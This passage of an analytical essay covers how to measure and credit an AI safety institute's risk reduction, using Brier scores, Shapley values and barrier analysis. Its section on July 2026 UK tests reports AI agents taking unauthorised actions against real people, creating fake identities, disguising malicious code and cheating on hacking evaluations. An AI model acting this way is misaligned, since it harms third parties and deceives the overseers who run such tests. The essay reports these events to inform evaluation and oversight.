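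The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an expert gives each of ten attacks a 0.3 chance of appearing in public, and seven of them do. The average score is

0.7 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.37.

Someone who answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. The evaluator should give less weight to this expert's estimates of the chance of exploitation, or at least ask why the forecasts were so low.

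The Coast Guard could have run such a test using the around 400 port security exercises it took part in each year. Its experts could have predicted how often a patrol would intercept a mock attacker, then compared their predictions with the results. The federal assessment listed a plan to use exercise data to reduce the uncertainty in the experts' estimates, but gave its status as "no action taken".

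The remedy works better for some inputs than for others. Repeat searches provide direct evidence on whether others would have missed a flaw, and logs and public forums provide some evidence on whether people would have exploited it. Hardly any events provide evidence on whether serious harm would have followed. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was not clearly related to their views on long-term risk, so an expert's good score on the first two inputs is weak support for their estimate of the third. An institute should therefore publish the three estimates separately, with the scores for the first two, so that readers can replace the 0.02 with their own figure.

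## Dividing credit among several actors

The expert panel in the invented case estimated that the institute's report avoided an expected loss of £400,000. The developer could claim £1 million, because the flaw would have stayed open if its engineers had never fixed it, and the panel's figures put the expected loss from an open flaw at 0.1 × 0.02 × £500 million. Each claim correctly describes what would have happened without that one actor. But a ministry that adds them up will record £1.4 million of prevented harm from a flaw with an expected loss of only £1 million.

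### Removing one actor at a time

If each actor is credited with the reduction in risk that would be lost without it, the credits often don't add up to the joint result. Suppose an institute has a 0.5 chance of catching a given flaw before release, and the developer's own testers independently have a 0.6 chance. Both miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so together they catch it with probability 0.8. Without the institute the chance would be 0.6, so the institute gets credit for 0.2. Without the testers it would be 0.5, so they get credit for 0.3. The two credits total 0.5, which leaves 0.3 of the joint result unassigned.

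The missing 0.3 is the chance that both testers would catch the flaw. In those cases, removing only one of them changes nothing. This is overdetermination, in which a result has two or more causes, each sufficient on its own. Unlike pre-emption, it doesn't require one actor to act before the other.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit answers that they killed the victim together, so we have to judge the pair as well as each person.

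Removal assigns too much total credit when every actor is necessary. Suppose the institute must find the flaw and the developer must fix it, and together they succeed with probability 0.8. If either is missing, the chance of success is zero, so each gets credit for the whole 0.8. The credits add up to 1.6, which counts the same result twice. Halving the credits would correct this case, but halving them for the two testers would leave even more of the result unassigned.

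### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide a joint result so that the shares always add up to the whole. Each actor's share, called its Shapley value, is the amount it adds to the result, averaged over every order in which the actors could have joined. Two testers, for example, could have joined in only two orders.

| Order of joining | Institute adds | Developer adds |
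|---|---|---|
| Institute first | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Developer first | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

When one actor must find the flaw and another must fix it, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds 0.8. Averaged over the two possible orders, each actor's share is 0.4, and the shares add up to 0.8.

For any number of actors, the share of actor i is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

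where n is the number of actors, S is a group that doesn't include i, s is the number of members in S, and v(S) is what that group would achieve without anyone else. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) explains why to choose the Shapley value over other formulas. The shares add up to the total, actors who contribute equally get equal shares, and an actor who never adds anything gets nothing. If a result has two separate parts, an actor's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties.

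The formula divides the credit for each flaw equally among the testers who would have caught it. The institute gets 0.2 for the flaws only it would catch, plus half of the 0.3 for the flaws both testers would catch.

Adding a third tester changes each tester's share of the credit. If a private firm would catch the flaw with probability 0.4, independently of the other two, the chance that at least one of the three catches it is 0.88.

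| Tester | Credit by removal, three testers | Shapley value, two testers | Shapley value, three testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Developer | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Private firm | 0.08 | – | 0.22 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The firm raises the joint result by only 0.08 but receives 0.22 of the credit. The other 0.14 comes out of the shares of the institute and the developer, although both test as well as before. An institute's share may therefore fall from one year to the next only because more actors are sharing the credit.

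The shares also depend on what the evaluator treats as given. The figures for two testers assume that somebody will fix any flaw they catch. But only the developer can change its model, so the institute would achieve nothing alone. Once the fix is counted, the developer alone achieves 0.6 and the two together achieve 0.8. The institute's Shapley value is the average of 0 and 0.2, or 0.1, and the developer's is 0.7. For the flaw that threatened £1 million, which everyone else would have missed with probability 0.4, the same method gives the institute £200,000 and the developer's side £800,000.

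The choice of who counts as one actor matters just as much. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If the state counts as one actor, the charity gets credit for half of the extra 500,000, because the reminders would be useless without the vaccines. If the state counts as ten bodies that are all necessary, the charity is one of eleven contributors and gets credit for only about 45,000. The same reminders then cost $2.20 per credited vaccination instead of $0.40.

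An agency could exploit equal sharing by splitting itself into units. Suppose an institute and a developer each get half the credit for a fix. If the institute splits into one unit that finds flaws and another that reports them, and both are necessary for the fix, each of the three actors gets a third, so the institute's share rises from a half to two thirds.

### How engineers credit barriers

Engineers face a similar problem when several barriers stand between a fault and an accident. In a method called layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often each barrier fails when needed and multiply the probabilities. The same calculation works for AI safeguards. Suppose attackers make 100 serious attempts a year to misuse a model. The model's refusal training fails to stop 10% of them, the developer's monitoring misses 20%, and its system for banning accounts is too slow 50% of the time.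 If the failures are independent, the number of successful attempts is

100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 a year.

Engineers compare the barriers using importance measures. One of these, risk achievement worth, is the factor by which risk would rise if a barrier were gone.

| Barrier | Successes a year without it | Risk achievement worth | Shapley share of the 99 attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 10 | 10 | 43.5 |
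| Monitoring | 5 | 5 | 36 |
| Account bans | 2 | 2 | 19.5 |

Removing just one barrier would add 9, 4 or 1 successful attacks, depending on which barrier it was. These figures add up to only 14, although the barriers together stop 99 attacks. The shortfall has the same cause as the 0.3 shortfall in the example of the two testers. This isn't a problem for engineers, because they use importance measures to decide which barrier needs the most careful maintenance and have no reason to add them up.

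Engineers also calculate how far risk would fall if a barrier never failed. Here the result is the same for all three barriers, since any one of them would stop every attack if it were perfect. Each team could therefore promise to eliminate the whole risk when asking for money to improve its own barrier.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently. The fire at Browns Ferry was so dangerous because it disabled much of the reactor's cooling equipment at once. AI safeguards can share a weakness too. Suppose 5 of the 100 attempts use an obscure language that defeats both the refusal training and the monitoring. The refusal training still fails 10 times in total and the monitoring 20 times, but they now fail together on about 5.8 attempts instead of 2. The number of successful attacks rises from 1 a year to about 2.9.

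The shared weakness also changes how much each barrier contributes. Removing the monitoring would now add 2.1 successful attacks instead of 4, because it often fails on the same attempts as the refusal training. Removing the account bans would add 2.9 instead of 1, because they don't depend on reading the language. Each barrier's own failure rate stays the same, so an evaluator who looked only at those rates would miss these changes.

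Testers can also miss the same flaws. If the institute catches only flaws that the developer's testers would also catch, the two together catch 0.6 of all flaws, the same as the developer alone. Removing the institute would then not harm the public. Its Shapley value would still be 0.25, because it would catch flaws if the developer weren't testing. If their searches overlapped as little as possible, they would together catch every flaw, and the institute would add 0.4 to the developer's 0.6.

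### Shares or marginal effect

People who evaluate charities have argued over cases like the institute with a share of 0.25 and no effect. Many of them belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. In his 2019 essay, Sempere argued that charities and donors should aim for the highest Shapley value per dollar instead of the largest difference they make individually.

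In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they fund the large project, each can truthfully claim all 15 units, because it would have failed without either of them. If they fund separate projects, each can claim only 10. Donors who want the largest claim will therefore choose the large project, even though the separate projects produce 20 units in total. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the large project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who want the highest Shapley value will choose the separate projects.

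The opposing view is that each individual claim is correct, and the mistake is adding them together. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay that Sempere quotes, describes a donor who gives $1 million to effective charities because one organisation persuaded her to give and another recommended where. If any one of the three had been missing, the $1 million would not have arrived, so each made a difference of $1 million. Compared with a world without any of them, the three together also made a difference of $1 million. In the discussion below the essay, its defenders add that Alice's real options include agreeing with Bob to fund separate projects, which would gain 5 units. That is true, but it helps only if Alice knows about Bob and he is willing to cooperate.

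Parfit had already argued against a cruder method, which divides credit equally among everyone who takes part. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four people are ready to do this. A fifth could join them or save ten people elsewhere. Under equal division, the fifth would be credited with twenty lives for joining and only ten for going elsewhere. Someone who chose the option with more credit would join, and the ten would die even though the miners could have been saved without a fifth person.

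Sempere (2020) replies in *Shapley Values II* that Shapley values give the right answer here. They do if the calculation credits each smaller group with the best result it could have achieved. The fifth person's share is then 28 lives for leaving and 26 for joining. Leaving raises the total by 10 lives but the fifth person's share by only 2, because the formula divides any change in the full group's result equally among its five members. In this set-up, whatever raises the total also raises everyone's share, so the shares rank the options correctly but greatly understate the difference between them.

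That becomes a problem when someone compares a share with a cost. The discussion of *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* includes an example in which a $2 action would make a project succeed and produce $1 billion of benefits. If the actor deserves only a billionth of the credit, the action seems to be worth $1, so someone who compared that with the $2 cost would let the project fail. One commenter suggested subtracting everyone's costs before dividing the benefits. This solves the problem because spending the $2 then raises the net total by almost $1 billion, which increases everyone's share.

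The philosopher Toby Ord raised another objection, which Sempere quotes. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the large project. Alice can now complete it and produce 15 units, or fund a separate project and produce 10. A simple Shapley calculation credits her with 7.5 units for completing the large project and 10 for the separate one, so if she follows it, she chooses the separate project and produces 5 fewer units. Ord suggests treating decisions that others have already made as fixed, and sharing credit only among people whose decisions are still open.

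Sempere replies that this would reward whoever commits first. If Bob knows that Alice will always complete what he starts, he can choose the project for both of them. An AI developer could similarly announce that it will no longer look for biological flaws. The institute's tests would then make a much larger difference, the Treasury would have good reason to pay for more of them, and the developer would have moved a cost to taxpayers. A funder that deals with the same companies every year should therefore estimate both what its money will achieve this year and how those companies will respond next year.

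Marginal effect is still the right guide for spending the next pound, provided it includes such responses. Suppose £1 million would raise the institute's chance of catching a flaw from 0.5 to 0.6, or the private firm's from 0.4 to 0.55. Giving the money to the institute would raise the joint chance from 0.88 to 0.904, while giving it to the firm would raise the joint chance to 0.91. The firm should get the money, although the institute's Shapley value is higher.

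Shares are better for dividing an existing total. *Shapley values an introductory example* applies the formula to a team of three card players with 300 points, and its main argument for the formula is that shares that add up to the total help avoid double counting. A ministry that publishes one figure for prevented harm and wants to break it down by agency also needs shares that add up to the total.

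Sempere imagines that saving a life takes four organisations, each spending $5,000. If all four have to spend another $5,000 to save another life, that life costs $20,000, which is the price the Shapley calculation gives. If the other three have already paid and their work would otherwise go to waste, a donor can save a life for $5,000. Each price is correct in its own case, so a funder has to find out whether the other organisations have spare capacity.

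By 2020 Sempere had become less enthusiastic about Shapley values. He distinguished several uses of credit, including deciding what to do together, rewarding people, punishing them and dividing a result, and concluded that Shapley values handle the social uses imperfectly. In one of his examples, an altruistic project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and calls Anna, who supplies all the money and work. In another version, Pamela makes the same call and then supplies half the money and work. If the project needed both people, Peter gets as large a share of the credit as Pamela. By the same rule, an institute that forwards a stranger's email about a flaw to a developer could earn as much credit as one that spent a month finding the flaw.

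### When to report a joint result

Calculating a Shapley value requires knowing what every possible group of actors would have achieved. Three actors can form seven groups, but the evaluator observes the result of only one, the group of all three. Fifty agencies can form more than a quadrillion groups. Sampling some of the orders in which agencies could join reduces the computation, but the evaluator must still estimate the results that were never observed.

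Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, think the Shapley value is unusable for some of the most important charitable work because it requires knowing what smaller groups of actors would have achieved. One example is campaigning against harmful customs such as foot-binding in China. A family that gave up the custom alone harmed its daughter's chances of marriage, so early campaigning appeared to achieve little. Once enough families had given it up, the custom collapsed within a generation. Nobody could have known in advance how many families it would take, so nobody could have calculated what a smaller group of campaigners would have achieved.

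A voluntary safety standard may work the same way. Developers might ignore it until several large customers demand it, then all adopt it within months. If an institute wrote the standard, a ministry promoted it and an insurer required it, any division of credit among them would depend on guesses about what two of them could have done without the third. It is better to report that the three achieved the adoption together.

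An evaluator should also refuse to divide credit if reasonable choices about who counts as an actor change the answer a lot, as they did for the Indian charity. If no decision depends on the division, it isn't worth working out or arguing over.

A joint report needs a way to decide which bodies to credit, since every body that attended a meeting may want to be named. Parfit's test is to find the smallest group whose members would have changed the result if they had all acted differently. Suppose two people shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. The two shooters are the smallest group that could have prevented the death. Adding Fred Astaire would make the group larger than necessary, so he is not responsible. Similarly, if an institute and a developer would each have found a flaw without the other, both get credit under the test, but the official who forwarded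 the paperwork does not. The test doesn't settle every case. When five people stand on a platform that needs only four, any two of them could have changed the result by staying off, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit admits that this case requires something more.

A 1993 law required each US federal department to measure its own performance. Murphy and Carnevale (2001), in *The Challenge of Developing Cross-Agency Measures*, point out that this can mislead, because a single department's figures imply that it caused any change in them. The largest attempt at joint reporting in the US government at the time concerned illegal drugs. More than 50 agencies worked on drug control, with a combined budget of over $19 billion. If drug use fell, the police, customs officers, schools and clinics could all have claimed credit.

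The White House's drug policy office had few formal powers, so it had to persuade the agencies to cooperate. From 1996 it brought together more than 250 people in committees and working groups to agree on common goals and measures. Participants told Murphy and Carnevale that they liked being included and getting to debate the basic principles of drug policy, but found the process slow and cumbersome. They also resented the office for later imposing more ambitious targets than the working groups had set. Murphy and Carnevale call the system credible, though Carnevale was a senior official at the office while it was building the system. The system showed that dozens of agencies could agree on what to measure, but not that they reduced drug use.

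Joint reporting can conceal that one agency did nothing. An institute and a developer can avoid this by publishing what each did alongside the joint total. In the earlier example of separate searches, they found 38 flaws between them. The institute alone found 8, the developer alone found 18, and both found the other 12. The 8 show what the public would have lost without the institute. For shares that add up to the total, the 12 can be divided equally, which gives the institute 14 and the developer 24. The institute would probably prefer to claim 20, the number it found, and the developer 38, because it fixed them all.

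### Agreeing on a rule in advance

An institute, a developer and a private testing firm could sign a one-page agreement on how to divide credit before the search for flaws begins. A fair rule is easier to agree on at that stage because none of them yet knows how many flaws it will find, or how many of those another party will also find, and so cannot tell which rule would favour it.

The plan for dividing credit should name the actors and state that their shares will stay the same if one of them reorganises, so that nobody can gain by splitting into smaller units. It should also say whether the credit covers only finding flaws or fixing them too, since that choice alone moved the institute's share from 0.35 to 0.1. Each tester would then search for flaws separately and give its list to a neutral person before seeing anyone else's. Everyone who listed a flaw would get an equal share of the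 credit for finding it. If one side fails to hand over its list in time, the actors would publish only the joint total.

The serious drawback of equal division is that it rewards duplication. Suppose the institute has time to look for only one of two equally dangerous flaws. It is certain to find the first, but so is the developer. It has a 30% chance of finding the second, which nobody else will look for. Under the agreement, looking for the first flaw earns the institute half a credit, while looking for the second earns 0.3 credits on average. Yet only the second search can benefit the public, because the developer will find the first flaw anyway. The institute's managers should therefore choose searches by their marginal effect, and the Treasury shouldn't base the institute's budget on the number of credits it collects.

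## Putting the methods together to judge an AI safety institute

The Treasury still has to decide whether an institute is worth funding, so it needs to know which of the institute's claims are true. Each kind of claim has to be checked with a different method. The figures below are rough estimates of the evaluator's time.

| Claim | Method | Access needed | Cost | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
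| The institute found a certain number of flaws | Register of findings | The institute's own files | A few hours a week | Treating trivial and serious flaws alike |
| A report led to a fix | Process tracing | The developer's dated records | One to three weeks a case | Leaving out a rival explanation, such as another tester |
| The developer would have missed the flaw | Separate searches, or interviews where those are impossible | The developer's own list of flaws, or its engineers | A few days a case | Trusting engineers who overrate their own chances |
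| Advice changed a government decision | Process tracing and interviews | Drafts, emails and officials | Several weeks a case | Crediting whichever adviser the minister quoted |
| Years of testing made safeguards stronger | Contribution analysis | Test results over time, and staff at several companies | Several months | Changing the theory until it fits |
| A fix removed a certain amount of risk | Expert elicitation | Outside experts, some with security clearance | One to two months | Presenting a guess as a precise figure |
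| The institute deserves a certain share of the credit | Shapley value or a joint total | Estimates of what each group would have achieved | A few days, once the rest is done | Choosing the list of actors that gives the preferred answer |

The UK government's guidance on evaluating its own AI tools tells evaluators to consider experiments first. It recommends theory-based methods, such as contribution analysis, for complex systems and unpredictable outcomes. An institute can run experiments on minor flaws, for example by delaying a random half of its reports about them, but it has to combine the other methods for serious flaws.

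The guidance also says that high-profile, uncertain or instructive programmes deserve more substantial evaluation, and AISI is all three. One per cent of its £66 million budget would provide £660,000 a year, enough for perhaps five or six evaluators.

### An evaluation from start to finish

The institute should keep a register of findings from its first day, because nobody can reliably reconstruct one later. Each entry should give the date, the model, how testers found the flaw, and which other safeguards would have had to fail for it to cause harm. It should also record when the institute told the developer, what the developer did, and whether the fix worked when tested again. The register should include flaws the developer never fixed, tests that found nothing, and accidents during testing. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, could keep a dated copy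 so nobody can quietly remove an entry.

Before the developer responds to a report, the tester who wrote it records three probabilities: that the developer already knew about the flaw, that it would have found the flaw within 30 days without the report, and that it will fix the flaw before release. The developer's records later show whether it knew and whether it fixed the flaw in time. Suppose testers thought on average that the developer had a 20% chance of already knowing, but the records show that it knew about 45% of the flaws. The testers overrated the novelty of their findings, so the evaluator should also be wary of their 30-day forecasts, which nobody can check directly.

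Tracing every entry would take too much work. Suppose the institute reported 120 flaws in a year, ten of them severe. An evaluator could trace all ten and a random 20 of the other 110. Suppose the institute's report led to the fix in eight of the severe cases and nine of the 20. If the same 45% holds for all 110, the reports led to about 50 of those fixes, or about 58 in total. But 20 is a small sample, and the true total could easily be anywhere from 36 to 79. Tracing 20 more would narrow that to about 44 to 71. Whatever the sample size, the evaluator must choose the cases, because the institute would naturally choose ones where its help had been acknowledged.

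Interviews should follow within about a month of each fix, so the evaluator has to draw the sample throughout the year rather than at the end. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle here than in most evaluations. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that AISI's staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements. Former employees of AI companies told a House of Commons committee that contractual restrictions can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The evaluator should get written permission from both the institute and the developer before approaching anyone.

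Elicitation comes late because it is expensive and the earlier work shows where it is needed. If interviews suggest that the developer would have found five of the eight severe flaws before release anyway, the expert panel has to consider only the other three.

An evaluator from outside the institute has to run all of this and see the confidential files. A parliamentary committee could appoint the evaluator, since AISI and its parent department, DSIT, both have an interest in the result. The National Audit Office has a legal right to see the department's papers, but not the developers'. According to DSIT's latest annual report (2026), AISI has secured access agreements with the major developers. The next versions could let the evaluator read the developers' tickets for the sampled flaws. The evaluator could then publish the number of flaws in each severity band, the verdict on each case and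 the probabilities behind it, without describing any attack.

### What officials have claimed

In March 2026 an MP asked how AISI receives systematic information about AI incidents in critical national infrastructure. In the government's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister replied that close collaboration with developers allowed them to share information (Narayan, 2026). He added that AISI's testing had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. He didn't describe any system for reporting incidents or say how many vulnerabilities there were.

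The two companies' September 2025 accounts confirm that AISI found flaws and that the companies acted on some of them. But "a large number" could mean 15 or 1,500, so the claim is almost impossible to disprove.

Officials do publish counts for other work. According to The Tribune, Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used advanced AI to help find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities. He also said that the government's monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The claim about time is more useful because it includes a comparison, which shows that attackers have 42 fewer days to exploit a typical weakness. The drop could be partly because the weaknesses were easier to fix, but an evaluator could check that. AISI could publish the same measure for the flaws it reports to developers.

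DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 is also more precise about software than about AISI. DSIT says that Consult, an AI tool for analysing responses to public consultations, saved £200,000 and 2,418 staff hours on three consultations. For AISI, it lists publishing the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as the "key achievement". A publication reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, and DSIT doesn't link this one to any decision. Even the *Trends Report*'s 40-fold finding doesn't show that AISI made safeguards stronger.

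DSIT lists AISI's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust". The outcome's only indicator is the percentage of adults who report experiencing potentially harmful online content or behaviour in the past four weeks. It was 63% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 2024, and 66% in mid-2025. The survey asks about roughly 50 types of online harm, so preventing a biological attack would not change the result. To lower the figure by one percentage point, AISI would have to protect about half a million adults from every type of harm on the list for four weeks.

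The £240 million for AISI appears under a different outcome, growth, whose indicators include research spending and the number of new billion-dollar start-ups. DSIT is updating its indicators but draws them from public sources, and most of the evidence about AISI's work is confidential. DSIT also changed its outcomes in December 2025 and never published the plan it had agreed for the year. Outsiders therefore can't compare AISI's results with goals DSIT set in advance.

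Elsewhere in the report, DSIT takes credit for a quiet year, stating that its main risks did not materialise and that this "largely reflects the effective application of mitigations and governance". One of these risks, which DSIT rated "very likely", was that public services could go offline for days or weeks. If that rating already took the mitigations into account, a quiet year suggests that it was too high. If it didn't, the credit depends on DSIT's own opinion of what would have happened without them. The year-end list of ten risks does not include the misuse of advanced AI, but it covers only risks to DSIT's own work.

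In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri made a more specific claim in the press, that AISI had identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" by testing models before release, and linked to DSIT's annual report. DSIT's review of its performance against its outcomes mentions more than 30 tested models but gives no count of flaws. The claim more likely comes from *Our 2025 year in review*, which Beaumont (2025) wrote as AISI's director. It used the same phrase about AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards.

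Beaumont's claim is narrower than the later one because it covers one type of safeguard at two companies. It also leaves out how many of the flaws AISI found before release and how many the companies fixed. The number may well be right, but verifying it would require AISI's records.

Narayan has also described Britain's access to models before release as "really, really unique", shared only with the US, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Access lets AISI do its work, but it reduces no risk until AISI finds something and somebody acts on it. The 17-day interruption a few weeks later showed that AISI could lose that access.

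The best public claim about CAISI, that its report led OpenAI to fix ChatGPT Agent within a day, is stronger than any of these. Other work by CAISI provides information, with no claim that it prevented harm. In July 2026, for instance, AISI and CAISI published a preliminary joint assessment that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was behind the leading closed American models at hacking. To credit the two institutes with reducing risk, an evaluator would have to find a decision that the assessment changed and record the benefit as one joint result.

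The grades below follow Befani's scale loosely, with "weak" added for claims that the evidence barely supports.

| Claim | Grade | Cheapest evidence that would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's report led OpenAI to fix ChatGPT Agent | Strong for this case | OpenAI's ticket for the fix |
| AISI found dozens of flaws in biological safeguards | Possible | Separate counts from OpenAI and Anthropic |
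| Developers fixed a large number of AISI's flaws before release | Possible, but too vague to test | A count by severity, with the dates of reports and fixes |
| The *Frontier AI Trends Report* reduced risk | Weak | One decision that changed after a minister or company read it |
| DSIT's mitigations kept its main risks from materialising | Weak | Records of specific failures that the mitigations stopped |

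All of these claims came from the institutes, their governments or the companies they test. Outside scrutiny has mostly concerned AISI's powers. In November 2026 the same Commons committee concluded that AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, and recommended a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit a release. The committee took evidence from developers and former employees, but taking evidence is not the same as estimating how much risk AISI has removed.

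### The July 2026 tests

The most serious known incident to count against AISI came from its own testing. In July 2026, its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. They gave the AI agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. AISI reported that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs.

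In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to vouch for the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. A human maintainer refused to approve the code. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* (2026) reports that the episode lasted 34.5 hours. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its first alert. But nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents, so the alert came from general security monitoring, which noticed traffic through an anonymity network.

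AISI had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action, it published a finding that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. This showed that the models broke rules to succeed, though cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving strangers. AISI has admitted that it considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had also misconfigured some tasks, so agents wrongly believed they could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits.

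An evaluator can estimate this debit as the US nuclear regulator assesses a near miss, by asking how likely the remaining barriers were to fail. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there was a 10% chance of the maintainer approving the code, and that the approved code would have done £5 million of damage on average. The expected loss of £500,000 would more than cancel the £400,000 credited earlier to the invented flaw report. A debit close to zero would be hard to defend, because AISI itself wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

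AISI has also become more confident in its account of the damage. It first wrote that its investigations had "not evidenced" any real-world harm. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) stated that no real-world harm was caused. Three months of further investigation may justify the stronger wording, but an agency that wants credit for preventing harms that never became visible should be careful about treating a failure to find harm as proof that none occurred.

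AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, and the discovery deserves some credit. But OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents around the same time, so developers would probably have learned much the same lesson without AISI. In September AISI observed GPT-6 Astra carrying out unauthorised attacks of the same type in a simulation, which put no real maintainer at risk. The July accident may have given AISI the idea for that test, in which case the July discovery still deserves part of the credit.

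AISI says it has since improved its security and monitoring, and it planned an independent review by METR. METR is a sensible choice because it knows the field, but it is also an evaluator, and AISI says open internet access was common practice among evaluators. A second reviewer from another field, such as laboratory safety, might question habits that AI testers take for granted.

Other doubts concern AISI's future. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked in October whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI can no longer take its access for granted and faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits.

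These doubts should lower an evaluator's estimate of what the next year's budget is likely to achieve. If developers came to ignore one report in five, for example, the expected benefit of AISI's reports would fall by about a fifth, even if the reports were as good as before. The doubts shouldn't reduce the credit for past work, because a lack of legal power doesn't undo a fix that a developer has already made.

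### How scoring can distort an institute

An institute that is funded or praised according to how much risk reduction it is credited with has a reason to exaggerate the threat. In the invented flaw report, raising the estimated chance of serious harm from 0.02 to 0.1 increases the value of the fix from £400,000 to £2 million with no extra work by the institute. The Decoder notes that people accused OpenAI and Anthropic of fearmongering over similar incidents, and that the charge is harder to make against a government body. That is true as long as the body's budget doesn't depend on how frightening its findings are. To reduce the incentive to exaggerate, the Treasury could have a separate panel estimate the threat, and use the same estimate for every agency that claims to reduce it.

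Scoring also favours flaws that are easy to count. Beaumont's review credits the biological work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and a joint exercise with the company Grey Swan with finding 62,000. The two figures probably count different things, and an institute judged on the total could ignore its biological work without anyone noticing. Suppose a team can spend a month either finding 20 minor flaws, each worth £1,000 in avoided losses, or looking for a basic weakness in the safeguard's design. The second search has a 10% chance of success, and success would avoid £1 million of losses. It is worth £100,000 on average, compared with £20,000 for the minor flaws, but a team that spent one month a year on it would have nothing to report in nine years out of ten.

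Grouping flaws into severity bands reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the institute would then have a reason to call more of the flaws it finds severe. The evaluator should therefore regrade a random sample without seeing the institute's grades.

The institute may also become too lenient with developers. It already needs their permission to test unreleased models, and if its evaluation relied on their records and interviews, it would need their testimony too. Both sides benefit more from a published case in which the institute found a flaw and the developer promptly fixed it than from one in which the developer knew about a flaw for months and left it open.

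After the July tests, Anthropic said it was "grateful" to AISI for its "leadership on this incident", according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). Like other public thanks, the remark is weak evidence about AISI's performance. There is little sign so far that AISI has been lenient in return. It publicly attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's model, and it published its finding about GPT-6 Astra within a month of that model's launch. But outsiders can't see what AISI chooses not to publish, so the register should record every finding it withholds and why.

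Giving an institute a legal right of access to models would help more than any rule about scoring. The Commons committee listed the lack of this right and of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. With both, AISI could criticise a developer without fear of losing access to its next model, and the evaluator would depend less on interviews.

### Judging the work instead

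These distortions are a good argument for ignoring credit and judging an institute on the quality of its work. A reviewer can check whether its tests are reproducible, whether its reports reach developers in time to be useful, and whether other scientists rely on its methods. Most of Beaumont's ten achievements can be judged this way, without guessing what a terrorist would have done. They include a study of AI persuasion in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, and testing software that governments, companies and academics use around the world.

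Staff also control the quality of their work, but not whether someone attacks. Rewarding them for luck seems unfair and bad for recruitment. A quality review is also cheaper, which leaves more of the budget for testing.

The main weakness of this approach is that good work can be useless. A team could write a flawless report on a vulnerability that the developer had already fixed, and a quality reviewer would give it full marks. Reviewers also tend to apply their profession's standards, which may be wrong. By AISI's account, the settings behind the July accident were common practice, so a review that June might well have approved them. Developers' continued cooperation with AISI doesn't prove much either. Beaumont attributes it to the rigour of AISI's evaluations, but developers would also keep working with an institute that never embarrassed them.

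It is probably best to base annual reviews and pay on the quality of the institute's work, and to trace what came of a random sample of cases every two or three years. The sample would test the quality standards as well as the institute. If the reports that reviewers rated highest led to fixes no more often than the rest, the reviewers are rewarding the wrong things and should change what they look for.
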